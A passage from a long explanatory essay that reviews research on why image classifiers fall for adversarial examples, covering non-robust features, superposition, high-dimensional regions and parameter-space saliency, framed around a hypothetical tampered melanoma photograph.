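In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every deer was labeled "dog". To a person, the deer still looked like deer and the labels looked wrong. The new networks still did well on unaltered test images with correct labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was 87.9% and 64.4%.

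The version with fixed targets is the stricter test. A network that learned from visible shapes would learn to call deer "dog" and would get nearly every test image wrong. To recognise real dogs, the new network had to use the faint pattern that made the first network label an altered deer "dog". On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues built the same kind of training set with perturbations made for a robust network, the network trained on that set gave the true label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%, so it had learned from the shapes.

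*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that part of the result with random targets has another explanation. Random labels break the link between visible features and labels, so the new network can learn from even a slight strengthening of a visible dog-like feature. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the set with random targets, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the set with fixed targets. Such leakage therefore cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets.

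This result shows that standard attacks add patterns that also help classify new, unaltered images, and that a network can learn these patterns even when the visible content contradicts them. It does not show that every adversarial example contains such patterns, or how much the original network relied on them to classify ordinary images.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that a network can learn from mislabelled images without adversarial perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images still reached 49.7%. Wallace's interpretation was that the labels pass on information about the first network, a process known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this information consists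 of features, which is their own hypothesis. The second network could not learn to classify new images from the first network's mistakes unless those mistakes reflected useful patterns.

### Adversarial examples without a useful pattern

The main objection, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), appeared in the same discussion, which the online journal Distill published in August 2019. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern. Each step of the method pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting parameters, on the right one. A pattern that predicted the wrong class would affect all the networks, so the method avoids such patterns.

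When each colour value could change by at most 8/255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. The network trained on the new examples gave the true label for 2.5% of test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned only to apply the shifted labels to the original classes, such as "dog" to deer. Nakkiran calls adversarial examples of this kind bugs, because they exploit a flaw in one classifier rather than a property of the data.

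Adversarial errors can also arise when the data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little random noise in the pixels, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule separates the two kinds even under very large perturbations. But Nakkiran then trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels. This network changed its answer on almost every test image when each pixel moved by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. It had been robust after a single pass through the data and became vulnerable while it was memorising the wrong labels.

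In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that bugs exist and said that they had never meant to deny it. They had conceded this in a footnote to the original paper, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. They claimed that fixing bugs will not make networks robust as long as some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of why adversarial examples often transfer, that is, fool networks other than the one attacked. Separately trained networks learn similar useful patterns, so a perturbation that reverses one of them should fool many networks. Nakkiran's examples fit this account because they did not transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

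The reply is less convincing on how strongly networks prefer non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues point to the result of 43.7% true labels and 16.2% shifted ones. When Nakkiran ran a standard attack with the 8/255 limit, the order reversed, and the new network gave 23.7% true labels and 40.4% shifted ones. The preference therefore depends on how the attacker makes and measures the perturbations. Useful patterns are present in either case, because even 23.7% is far more than a network could score from the visible shapes.

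### How often attacks use useful patterns

Both sides accepted that the two kinds of adversarial example exist, but neither had measured how common each is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this by turning Nakkiran's idea into a score for individual images. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting parameters and averaged their outputs. They measured how much this average changed between the original image and the altered one, then divided by the typical change between ordinary images of the two classes. If a deer altered to be classified as a dog scores 1, the copies' average output has changed as much as it typically would between a real deer and a real dog. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the copies, so it probably exploits a bug in the attacked network.

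Two checks support the score. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments with wrong labels and got accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. With examples built by Nakkiran's method, which score low, the accuracies were only 11.3% and 7.8%. They also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label, while 85.7% of those built by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct one.

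The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with scores below 0.10 counted as bugs. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Largest change to any colour value | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Share of bugs among successful attacks, ordinary training | Share of bugs, sharpness-aware training |
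|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network exploited useful patterns. Bugs were common only among the smallest perturbations, and their share there depends heavily on the cut-off. At 1/255, only 23.1% of successful attacks scored below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuous scale.

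Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but did not make the useful patterns harder to reverse. Reversing them took an average change of 0.013 per colour value with either method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. Under attacks of size 3/255, sharpness-aware training raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 7.5%. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' prediction that repairing bugs would not be enough.

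The copies share the attacked network's design as well as its training data. If that design gave every copy the same flaw, for example through superposition, the score would wrongly count the flaw as a useful pattern. The experiments with wrong labels make this less likely for adversarial examples in general but cannot rule it out for a particular image.

Crawford and colleagues also returned to the experiment with rebuilt training data. A network trained on such data had 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They expected bugs to explain the gap, but only 9.6% of successful attacks on this network scored below 0.10. Although the data were meant to exclude non-robust features, the network had apparently learned them again. They conclude that the features a network learns depend on how it processes its input as well as on the data.

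### When the patterns mislead without an attacker

A useful feature only has to match the label on average, so it can point to the wrong label on a particular unaltered image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Natural Jammers*, 2026) looked for such cases among 50,000 ImageNet test images by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was more accurate overall (76.15% against 70.4%), but it got 2,140 images (4.28%) wrong that the adversarially trained network got right. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to "natural jammers", non-robust features that contradict the visible content.

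They tested this by removing fine detail from the images. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of the 2,140 images correctly. On images that both networks had originally classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 85.1%. They also transplanted the fine detail of misclassified images onto images that both networks had got right. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail causes errors only in combination with the rest of the original image.

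Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 images out of the group and brought 873 new ones in. The group also differed between types of network, with an overlap typically below 15% of the images in either group. An investigator who found a jammer in one classifier therefore could not assume that another classifier would fail on the same photograph.

The evidence that non-robust features caused these errors is suggestive but not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues selected the images because two networks disagreed about them, and any two networks disagree about some images. The ordinary network also had 0% accuracy on this group by definition, so changing the images could raise its score but not lower it. Removing fine detail corrected fewer than a third of the errors.

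### Where the fault lies

If the intruder's change to the melanoma photograph reversed a texture that really distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles, then the classifier did what its training rewarded, and the fault lies in the data or the training objective. Even so, every photograph in the data can be genuine and correctly labeled. The objective rewarded correct answers on ordinary photographs but not resistance to small changes.

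There is some evidence that the training objective matters more than the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features were of little use when transferred to self-supervised methods, which train networks without labels. They describe these features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. A manufacturer who blames the training data would therefore still have to explain the choice of training method.

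The manufacturer could answer that the shortcuts help patients. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the wrong-label experiment on five medical tasks in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Networks trained this way reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50% for guessing. The targets were random, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described. The loss of accuracy from giving up non-robust features is easier to measure. On unaltered tissue images, accuracy was 88.55% with ordinary training and 76.08% with adversarial training.

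That defence depends on where the clinic uses the classifier. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the tissue images, accuracy was 24.89% after ordinary training and 45.78% after adversarial training. A pattern can predict the label on the manufacturer's test images but fail on pictures from a worse camera. A manufacturer who knew that clinics used such cameras would have had a reason to train for robustness even without intruders.

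Someone may also have planted the pattern. Nakkiran points out that an attacker who can slightly alter every training image, while leaving the labels correct, can teach a network to confuse classes. Nakkiran calculates from the 43.7% result that a CIFAR-10 network would give the attacker's chosen wrong label that often, for example by calling cats "birds". A person checking the training set would find ordinary pictures with the right labels.

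If the pattern does not predict the label, the fault lies in the learned function, and the manufacturer can't say that the classifier learned a real property of melanomas. Investigators could test for this by training several copies of the classifier and giving them the altered photograph. If the copies still recognise the melanoma, the error probably comes from a bug in the version the clinic bought. Engineers could then check whether that version had memorised wrong labels, as Nakkiran's network did, and whether stopping training earlier would have prevented it.

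## Do adversarial errors come from how a network represents features?

If every retrained copy of the mole classifier makes the same error, the cause could be the design they share rather than the photographs. One possible flaw in the design is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, and many small changes to other features can make the network misread the one that matters. If superposition is the cause, adversarial errors could occur even when a dermatologist would accept every feature the network uses.

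### How overlapping features interfere

The activations of a layer with 512 units form a list h of 512 numbers, which is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, a list of numbers with length 1, then h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … . A later layer reads feature j by taking the product of vⱼ and h:

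vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), with the sum running over all features i other than j.

The first term is feature j's own activation. The sum is the interference from the other features, with each one's activation multiplied by its overlap with feature j. The overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 if the two features' directions are at right angles, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

A layer with 512 dimensions can represent up to 512 features without interference, by giving each one a direction at right angles to all the others. Any further feature has to overlap with some of them. Many networks go far beyond this limit. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations, and that the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 pieces of text from 4,096 activations.

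Packing features together works because most features are absent from most inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, two features in one dimension. One feature makes a single activation positive and the other makes it negative. A network can read the first from the positive part and the second from the negative part, and it errs only when both are present. The rarer the features, the closer this comes to a perfect reading, whereas no purely linear reading can account for more than half of the variation in each feature. With many features, a network can also subtract a small constant from each reading, so that weak interference falls below zero and disappears.

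An attacker can produce interference that ordinary inputs do not. Suppose 10,000 features each have an overlap of +0.05 or −0.05 with a target feature, which is typical of random directions in a layer with 400 dimensions. An ordinary photograph contains perhaps 20 of these features at strength 1. Their contributions partly cancel, so the interference is typically about 0.05 × √20, or 0.2.

An attacker spreads a perturbation of total size ε, measured as a straight-line distance, evenly over the 10,000 features. Each feature then changes by ε/100, because the square root of 10,000 is 100. If the attacker raises the features with positive overlap and lowers the others, every contribution has the same sign, and the target's reading moves by 10,000 × ε/100 × 0.05 = 5ε. Without overlap, the attacker could move it by at most ε. The 20 features in the photograph have a total size of about 4.5. A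 perturbation a tenth as large changes each feature by only 0.0045 but raises the target's reading by about 2.2, more than twice the reading if the target were present at strength 1.

This is the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues used, but superposition could also explain why training would leave a network with thousands of small weights that serve no purpose on any single input. The calculation assumes that the attacker can change each feature separately, but in practice the attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects many features at once.

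In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed the link between superposition and adversarial examples. They trained small networks and perturbed the inputs by up to a tenth of their average size. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these perturbations. They argued that more training data might not help, because packing features together is the best strategy for ordinary inputs even with unlimited data. They were reluctant to say how much of the problem in practical networks comes from superposition, since other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

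### Changing superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025) made a bolder case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used toy models, which are small, simple networks whose features the researcher chooses. Each model received 100 numbers, one per feature, compressed them into 20 units and was trained to reproduce all 100. The models didn't sort inputs into classes, so an attack's success was measured by how much worse it made the reconstruction.

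Models pack more features into the 20 units when each feature is rarer. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained 30 models on data in which features were present from 10% to 100% of the time, and measured how many features each model represented per dimension. Vulnerability generally rose with this number, but dipped when the features paired off in opposite directions, so that each overlapped with only one other.

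Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse by training models on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These models represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained on equally rare features. In a detailed comparison of an ordinary model with a robust one, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model.

The two interventions are not equally strong evidence. Making features rarer increases superposition, but it also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should work against their result, because rarer features leave fewer active units for an attack to act through. Adversarial training shows that robustness affects superposition, which is compatible with superposition causing vulnerability but does not establish it. The adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their level of superposition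 would suggest, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features or can directly raise or lower superposition. Gorton and Lewis state that the main limit of their work is that they cannot say how much superposition contributes to adversarial errors in real models. They looked for indirect evidence in versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand perturbations of different sizes. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The approximation was more accurate for the more robust networks. Since densely packed features should be harder to separate, they took this as a sign of less superposition.

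They also counted how many dictionary features an image activated. In the last stage of the network, unaltered images activated 126 on average, and images altered by a many-step attack activated 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features, but images altered by a one-step attack activated only 128.

Another measure suggests that superposition is not the general cause of adversarial errors. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but counted "effective features". If a layer uses n features equally, the count is n, and if it relies mostly on a few of them, the count is lower. (The count is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the features' shares in total activation.) If superposition were the general cause, adversarial training should always lower this count. It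 fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes but rose in tasks with two, to as much as double. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

Bereska and colleagues think the direction of the effect depends on how much capacity the network has relative to its task. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one with too little has to drop some. They describe their count as a proxy and their findings as correlations. Shi and colleagues doubt both measures because each depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the real features. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether robust training reduces superposition in real networks.

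### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether they could use the overlaps in a network to predict the perturbation an attacker will find. They began with an artificial task in which each class has its own block of input numbers and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. Researchers can compute the correct class after any perturbation, so they don't have to judge whether it has changed. The network has to pass the inputs through a layer with fewer units than there are classes, which forces the classes to overlap.

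A short proof gives the best perturbation. The activations are h = x₁e₁ + x₂e₂ + … , where eᵢ is the direction in which input i pushes them, and the score for class c is w_c · h. An attacker who wants to raise the score for a target class t relative to the source class s must increase the difference between the two scores, (w_t − w_s) · h. Changing each input i by δᵢ changes this difference by the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ = eᵢ · (w_t − w_s).

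By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the length of δ times the length of g, and it reaches that maximum only when δ and g point in the same direction. For a given length of δ, the strongest attack therefore changes each input in proportion to gᵢ. In the trained networks, the inputs for a class pushed h in roughly the same direction that the network used to read out that class, so gᵢ was roughly the overlap between the direction for input i's class and w_t − w_s.

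An example with three classes in two dimensions shows the consequence. If class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has direction (0, 1), an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the push is 0, and the attack does not change the inputs for class 3. If class 3 has direction (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41. The best attack then lowers the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1, although class 3 is neither the source nor the target. This change would seem arbitrary to a person looking at the perturbation.

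Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted perturbations with those that a standard gradient attack found. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

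This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the network is linear, g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and an attack that follows gradients should find it whether or not any classes overlap. Stevinson and colleagues got better evidence by changing the overlap. When the layer had as many units as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, although some of that drop may be because the task was harder. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes no longer changed its inputs.

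The overlaps also affect whether an attack transfers to another network. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the two networks have the same overlaps and the same best perturbation. Training tends to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other, so correlations in the data limit how a network can arrange its features. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when the inputs were correlated in pairs and to 98% when the correlations linked all the classes in a ring.

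For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, and added a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. They measured how well the overlaps predicted such side effects, excluding the source and target classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the added layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. The pattern also appeared without an added layer when a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of effective dimensions in the activations.

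Overlap therefore shapes the perturbation, at least in networks with a narrow layer. Whether it makes these networks vulnerable is another matter, and here the results are less favourable to the theory:

| CIFAR-10 networks | Two units in the added layer | Ten units |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 57.6% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, ε = 2/255 | 11.5% | 13.8% |
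| Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images | 50.2% | 77.2% |

Reducing the overlap to a fifth hardly changed accuracy under attack. Among attacks on images that the network had classified correctly, about 20% failed against the network with two units and about 15% against the one with ten, so the network with less overlap was slightly easier to fool. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability cannot be just a general weakness of small networks, because accuracy on degraded images rises with the width of the layer while accuracy under attack does not. That is fair, but the figures also suggest that most of the vulnerability does not come from overlap between the class directions. It may come from interference in earlier layers, which these measurements do not cover, or from something else.

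Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial errors but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and they expect that weakness to be superposition mainly in networks that are short of capacity. A mole classifier that measures only border irregularity and texture can be vulnerable without superposition. Even if each measurement has its own dimension, so that the two do not interfere, a tiny change in texture can reverse the answer because the classifier weights texture so heavily. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled experiments link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

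### Which features robust training discards

The theories of superposition and non-robust features may describe parts of one process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) returned to the toy models with 100 features and 20 units to find out what adversarial training removes. Elimadi made 30 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, to represent robust features, and 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2, to represent non-robust ones. At each of four levels of rarity, the adversarially trained model discarded exactly the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. The ordinary model kept all 100 at two of these levels.

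Elimadi infers that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it with fewer features to store. On this view, the reduced superposition that Gorton and Lewis found is a by-product of dropping those features.

The experiment's design makes the result less surprising. The attack could change an input by 10% of its average size, and the strong features account for nearly all of that size. When features are present 10% of the time, an input contains about three strong ones with values near 5.7, so the attacker can make a change of about 1, five times a weak feature's largest possible value. Because the attack can overwhelm any weak feature, a model gains little by storing something so unreliable. The model also has no labels to predict, so its weak features are merely small and don't meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust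 features. Elimadi acknowledges that these features only approximate the original idea and that the next step is to test the chain in real networks.

### Regions that fill the space of images

Other researchers look for the cause in the space of possible images, without reference to features. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions. They proved a bound relating a classifier's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake. They suggested that the shape of the data makes such mistakes hard to avoid. Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimensionality, but they attribute it to the network, where a different training method could reduce it.

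Their theory concerns a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is their name for the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They sampled this set by altering random noise until the probability passed 90%, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the variances of the images along their principal axes. It equals n when the images vary equally along n axes and not at all along the others.

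A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class spread over about 3,060 of them. Real photographs of one class spread over about 10 by the same measure, and about 20 by a measure based on distances between neighbouring images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, behaved similarly. The images it matched to a string of random letters spread over as many dimensions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom", more than 135,000 of 150,528. All the images in both sets looked like noise.

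A simplified model links high dimension to short distance. Suppose the region for a class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and effective radius R, placed at random in a space of D dimensions where every value lies between 0 and 1. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term is the distance across the dimensions that the ellipsoid lacks, each of which adds 1/6 on average. For D = 3,072, this term is about 509 if the ellipsoid has 20 dimensions and 2 if it has 3,060. The second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's own dimensions. In simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gained dimensions.

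The model gets the direction of the effect right but underestimates how vulnerable trained networks are. A perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3, so it would still fall well short of an ellipsoid at a squared distance of 50.

Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, that robustness is linked to low dimension, held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks that ranged from completely vulnerable to among the most robust available. The second, that an image should lie further from a region of lower dimension, also held. The average squared distance from random noise to the region was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and close to zero for those of highest dimension. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter.

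The most robust networks still had regions of about 250 dimensions, roughly 25 times as many as real photographs have. But in a few classes the dimension was closer to that of real images, and some of the pictures generated from noise in those classes were recognisable. One network that resisted 71% of attacks produced a horse, a dog and a deer from regions of 140, 133 and 80 dimensions respectively.

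The sampling method weakens the case that high dimension is the cause. Every sampled image began as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise, and their measured dimension will be close to 3,072. High dimension and short distance may then both result from the same sensitivity, with neither causing the other.

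The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. When they classify a photograph correctly, their confidence is typically only 60% to 70%, whereas that of ordinary networks is often 95% or more. The region sampled for a robust network therefore excludes many real photographs that the network classifies correctly. This difference in confidence could account for some of the fall in dimension.

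### What would tell the explanations apart

The table sets out the strongest evidence for each general explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence from changing the supposed cause | Evidence from correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | One-step attacks built on the theory succeed, but nobody has varied linearity alone | Against it: Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust networks were more linear |
| Non-robust features | Rebuilding the training images made networks more robust | Separately trained networks often err on the same altered images |
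| Superposition | In toy models, giving every class its own dimension removed adversarial errors | In image classifiers, overlaps predict the side effects of an attack |
| High-dimensional regions | None in trained networks | Robust networks have regions of lower dimension |

In a newer theory, adversarial errors come from the training procedure. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* argues that gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the data vary little, and that a network stays fragile if training has not converged along those directions. This theory predicts that better optimisation would help even with the same data and network.

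An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues favours non-robust features as an explanation of standard attacks on photographs. They trained new networks on adversarial images with the "wrong" labels, such as deer perturbed so that a network classified them as dogs, labelled "dog". The new networks learned to recognise real dogs. They should have learned little if the perturbations only activated thousands of unrelated features that happen to overlap with "dog". Gorton and Lewis reply that these features are themselves useful, so a network can learn from combinations of them, but they did not test this.

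The transfer of attacks between networks gives some support to superposition. If networks make the same errors because they learn the same useful features, then networks that solve the same task in the same way should share adversarial examples. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, every network learned the same classes from the same kind of evidence, but only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent. For attacks to transfer, the networks also had to arrange their features similarly.

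This complicates the proposed test for the mole classifier, in which investigators give the altered photograph to several retrained copies. If the copies classify it correctly, the original error may have come from either memorised labels or the way that one version arranged its features. If they repeat the error, they may have learned the same misleading texture, or correlations in the data may have led them all to the same arrangement. Testing copies of a different width would help to separate these two explanations, because a useful texture remains useful in a wider network, while the way features overlap changes.

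The two explanations also predict different effects of widening a network, and this difference matters most to engineers. If interference is the main cause, a wider network trained on the same photographs with the same objective should resist attacks better. Extra width will not help if the cause is a useful but fragile texture, because training will still reward the network for using it. Stevinson and colleagues came closest to testing this with their added layer, and robustness stayed flat. However, they varied only that layer, and a decisive test would have to change how much features overlap throughout a real network while holding everything else fixed.

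Much of the remaining evidence comes from comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which cannot distinguish between the explanations. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on non-robust features, reduces superposition in toy models, and is associated with smaller regions of confident classification. Any of these changes could cause the added robustness or only accompany the change that does.

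The explanations can all be true, because they describe different things. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, superposition is a way of storing features in a layer, and a high-dimensional region is a property of the trained network's outputs. The first two could together produce the third. For example, a mole classifier could learn a faint texture because it predicts melanoma, and store it in directions that overlap with thousands of others. As a result, a small change to almost any image could make the classifier call it "harmless".

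These explanations are not fully consistent, however. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features cannot explain why robust networks have smaller regions. The objection has some force, because if a network ignores a texture, changing that texture does not affect its output, which should make the region larger. It is hard to say how serious the conflict is until someone repeats their measurements with a threshold adjusted to each network's usual confidence.

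Because the two theories are compatible, experts for the two sides in the patient's case could each offer a true general explanation, one pointing to the photographs the manufacturer collected and the other to the size of the network it chose. Nobody can yet say how much each contributed. The manufacturer gains little from this uncertainty if the question is what it should have done. Without knowing which theory is right, it could have measured accuracy under attack and tried adversarial training, which makes networks more robust.

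## Can an error be traced to particular parameters?

The two experts in the patient's case can explain why classifiers of this kind are fragile, but neither has pointed to anything inside the classifier that the clinic bought. A case explanation might name the parameters responsible for this one wrong label. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) proposes a direct way to find them, called parameter-space saliency. It ranks the parts of an image classifier by how unusual their gradients are on the misclassified image.

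### How the ranking works

Networks such as ResNet group most of their weights into convolutional filters. A filter is a small block of weights that the network applies at every position in an image, or in an earlier layer's activations, to detect the same local pattern. Some filters respond to edges and others to textures. ResNet-50 has more than 20,000 filters.

The calculation starts from the gradient of the loss L for the misclassified image x and its correct label y. Levin and colleagues take the size of the gradient for each parameter θᵢ and ignore its sign:

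s(x, y)ᵢ = |∂L/∂θᵢ|

They average these sizes over all the parameters in a filter, which gives filter k a single value, s̄ₖ. They then compare this value with the filter's usual one. If μₖ is the filter's average value over a large set of images that the network did not see in training, and σₖ is its standard deviation over the same images, the filter's saliency is:

ŝₖ = (s̄ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Suppose a misclassified photograph gives one filter a value of 0.8, when that filter averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its saliency is 6. Another filter has a value of 2.0, but it averages 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its saliency is only 0.2. Ranking the filters by value alone would have put the second one higher.

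The comparison is necessary because filters in early layers have large gradients on almost every image. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because early filters detect edges and textures that most pictures contain, there are fewer of them, and their effects build up through the later layers.

The method takes seconds and works without the unaltered photograph, which would help if the clinic had kept only the altered one. But it needs the correct label, so it cannot detect an error on its own. In the patient's case, a biopsy would supply the label.

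### Switching off and adjusting the salient filters

Levin and colleagues tested the ranking by ablation, switching off part of a model to see how the output changes. They took every image that ResNet-50 misclassified in a standard ImageNet test set and set the weights of the network's most salient filters to zero. With the top 100 filters off, the network's confidence in the wrong class fell by up to 30%. Switching off 100 random filters lowered it by only about 7%, and switching off the 100 least salient had no effect.

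Switching off about 20 salient filters raised confidence in the correct class the most. Switching off about 30 corrected the most errors, 12%, and switching off more made results worse. Levin and colleagues expected this decline, because switching off a filter also removes any useful function it has.

They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further, using a single step on one misclassified image at a time. Updating only the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the images as often as updating the whole network.

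A repair would prove little if it worked only on the image used to make it, so they looked for other images with a similar list of saliencies. In most of these neighbours, the network had confused the same two classes. For one beagle that the network had confused with a basset hound, the neighbours were beagles and basset hounds photographed from above or without their legs in view. Leg length is a major difference between the breeds. On average, only 10.8% of a misclassified image's ten nearest neighbours were correctly classified, compared with 89.0% for a correctly classified image.

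Levin and colleagues fine-tuned the network on one image and tested it on that image's ten nearest neighbours from a separately collected set of photographs. Adjusting salient filters corrected more neighbours than adjusting the same number of random or least salient ones. But they chose the neighbours only from images that the network had already got wrong, so this test could not show whether the network began to misclassify images it had previously got right. They acknowledge that the fine-tuning introduced new errors.

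### From filters back to the image

Levin and colleagues also use these scores to locate a region of the photograph. They multiply the saliency of the top ten filters by 100 and calculate which pixels, if changed, would move the image's scores towards this exaggerated version.

In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a great white shark "killer whale", and the method highlighted a seal and a boat in the picture. Covering the seal lowered the network's confidence in "killer whale" but did not change the label. Covering all the most highlighted areas corrected the label. When Levin and colleagues pasted the seal and boat onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. ImageNet's pictures of killer whales often include similar man-made structures, so the network may have learned to associate sea creatures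 near such structures with that label.

This is a useful case explanation because Levin and colleagues checked it by changing the picture. A similar explanation would be harder to produce for an adversarial example, where the perturbation usually consists of tiny changes all over the image, so an investigator may not find any one region to cover.

### Tests on adversarial images

Levin and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes and did not test adversarial images. The adversarial attacks in their appendix make small changes to a network's parameters, and they singled out nearly the same filters as the gradient does.

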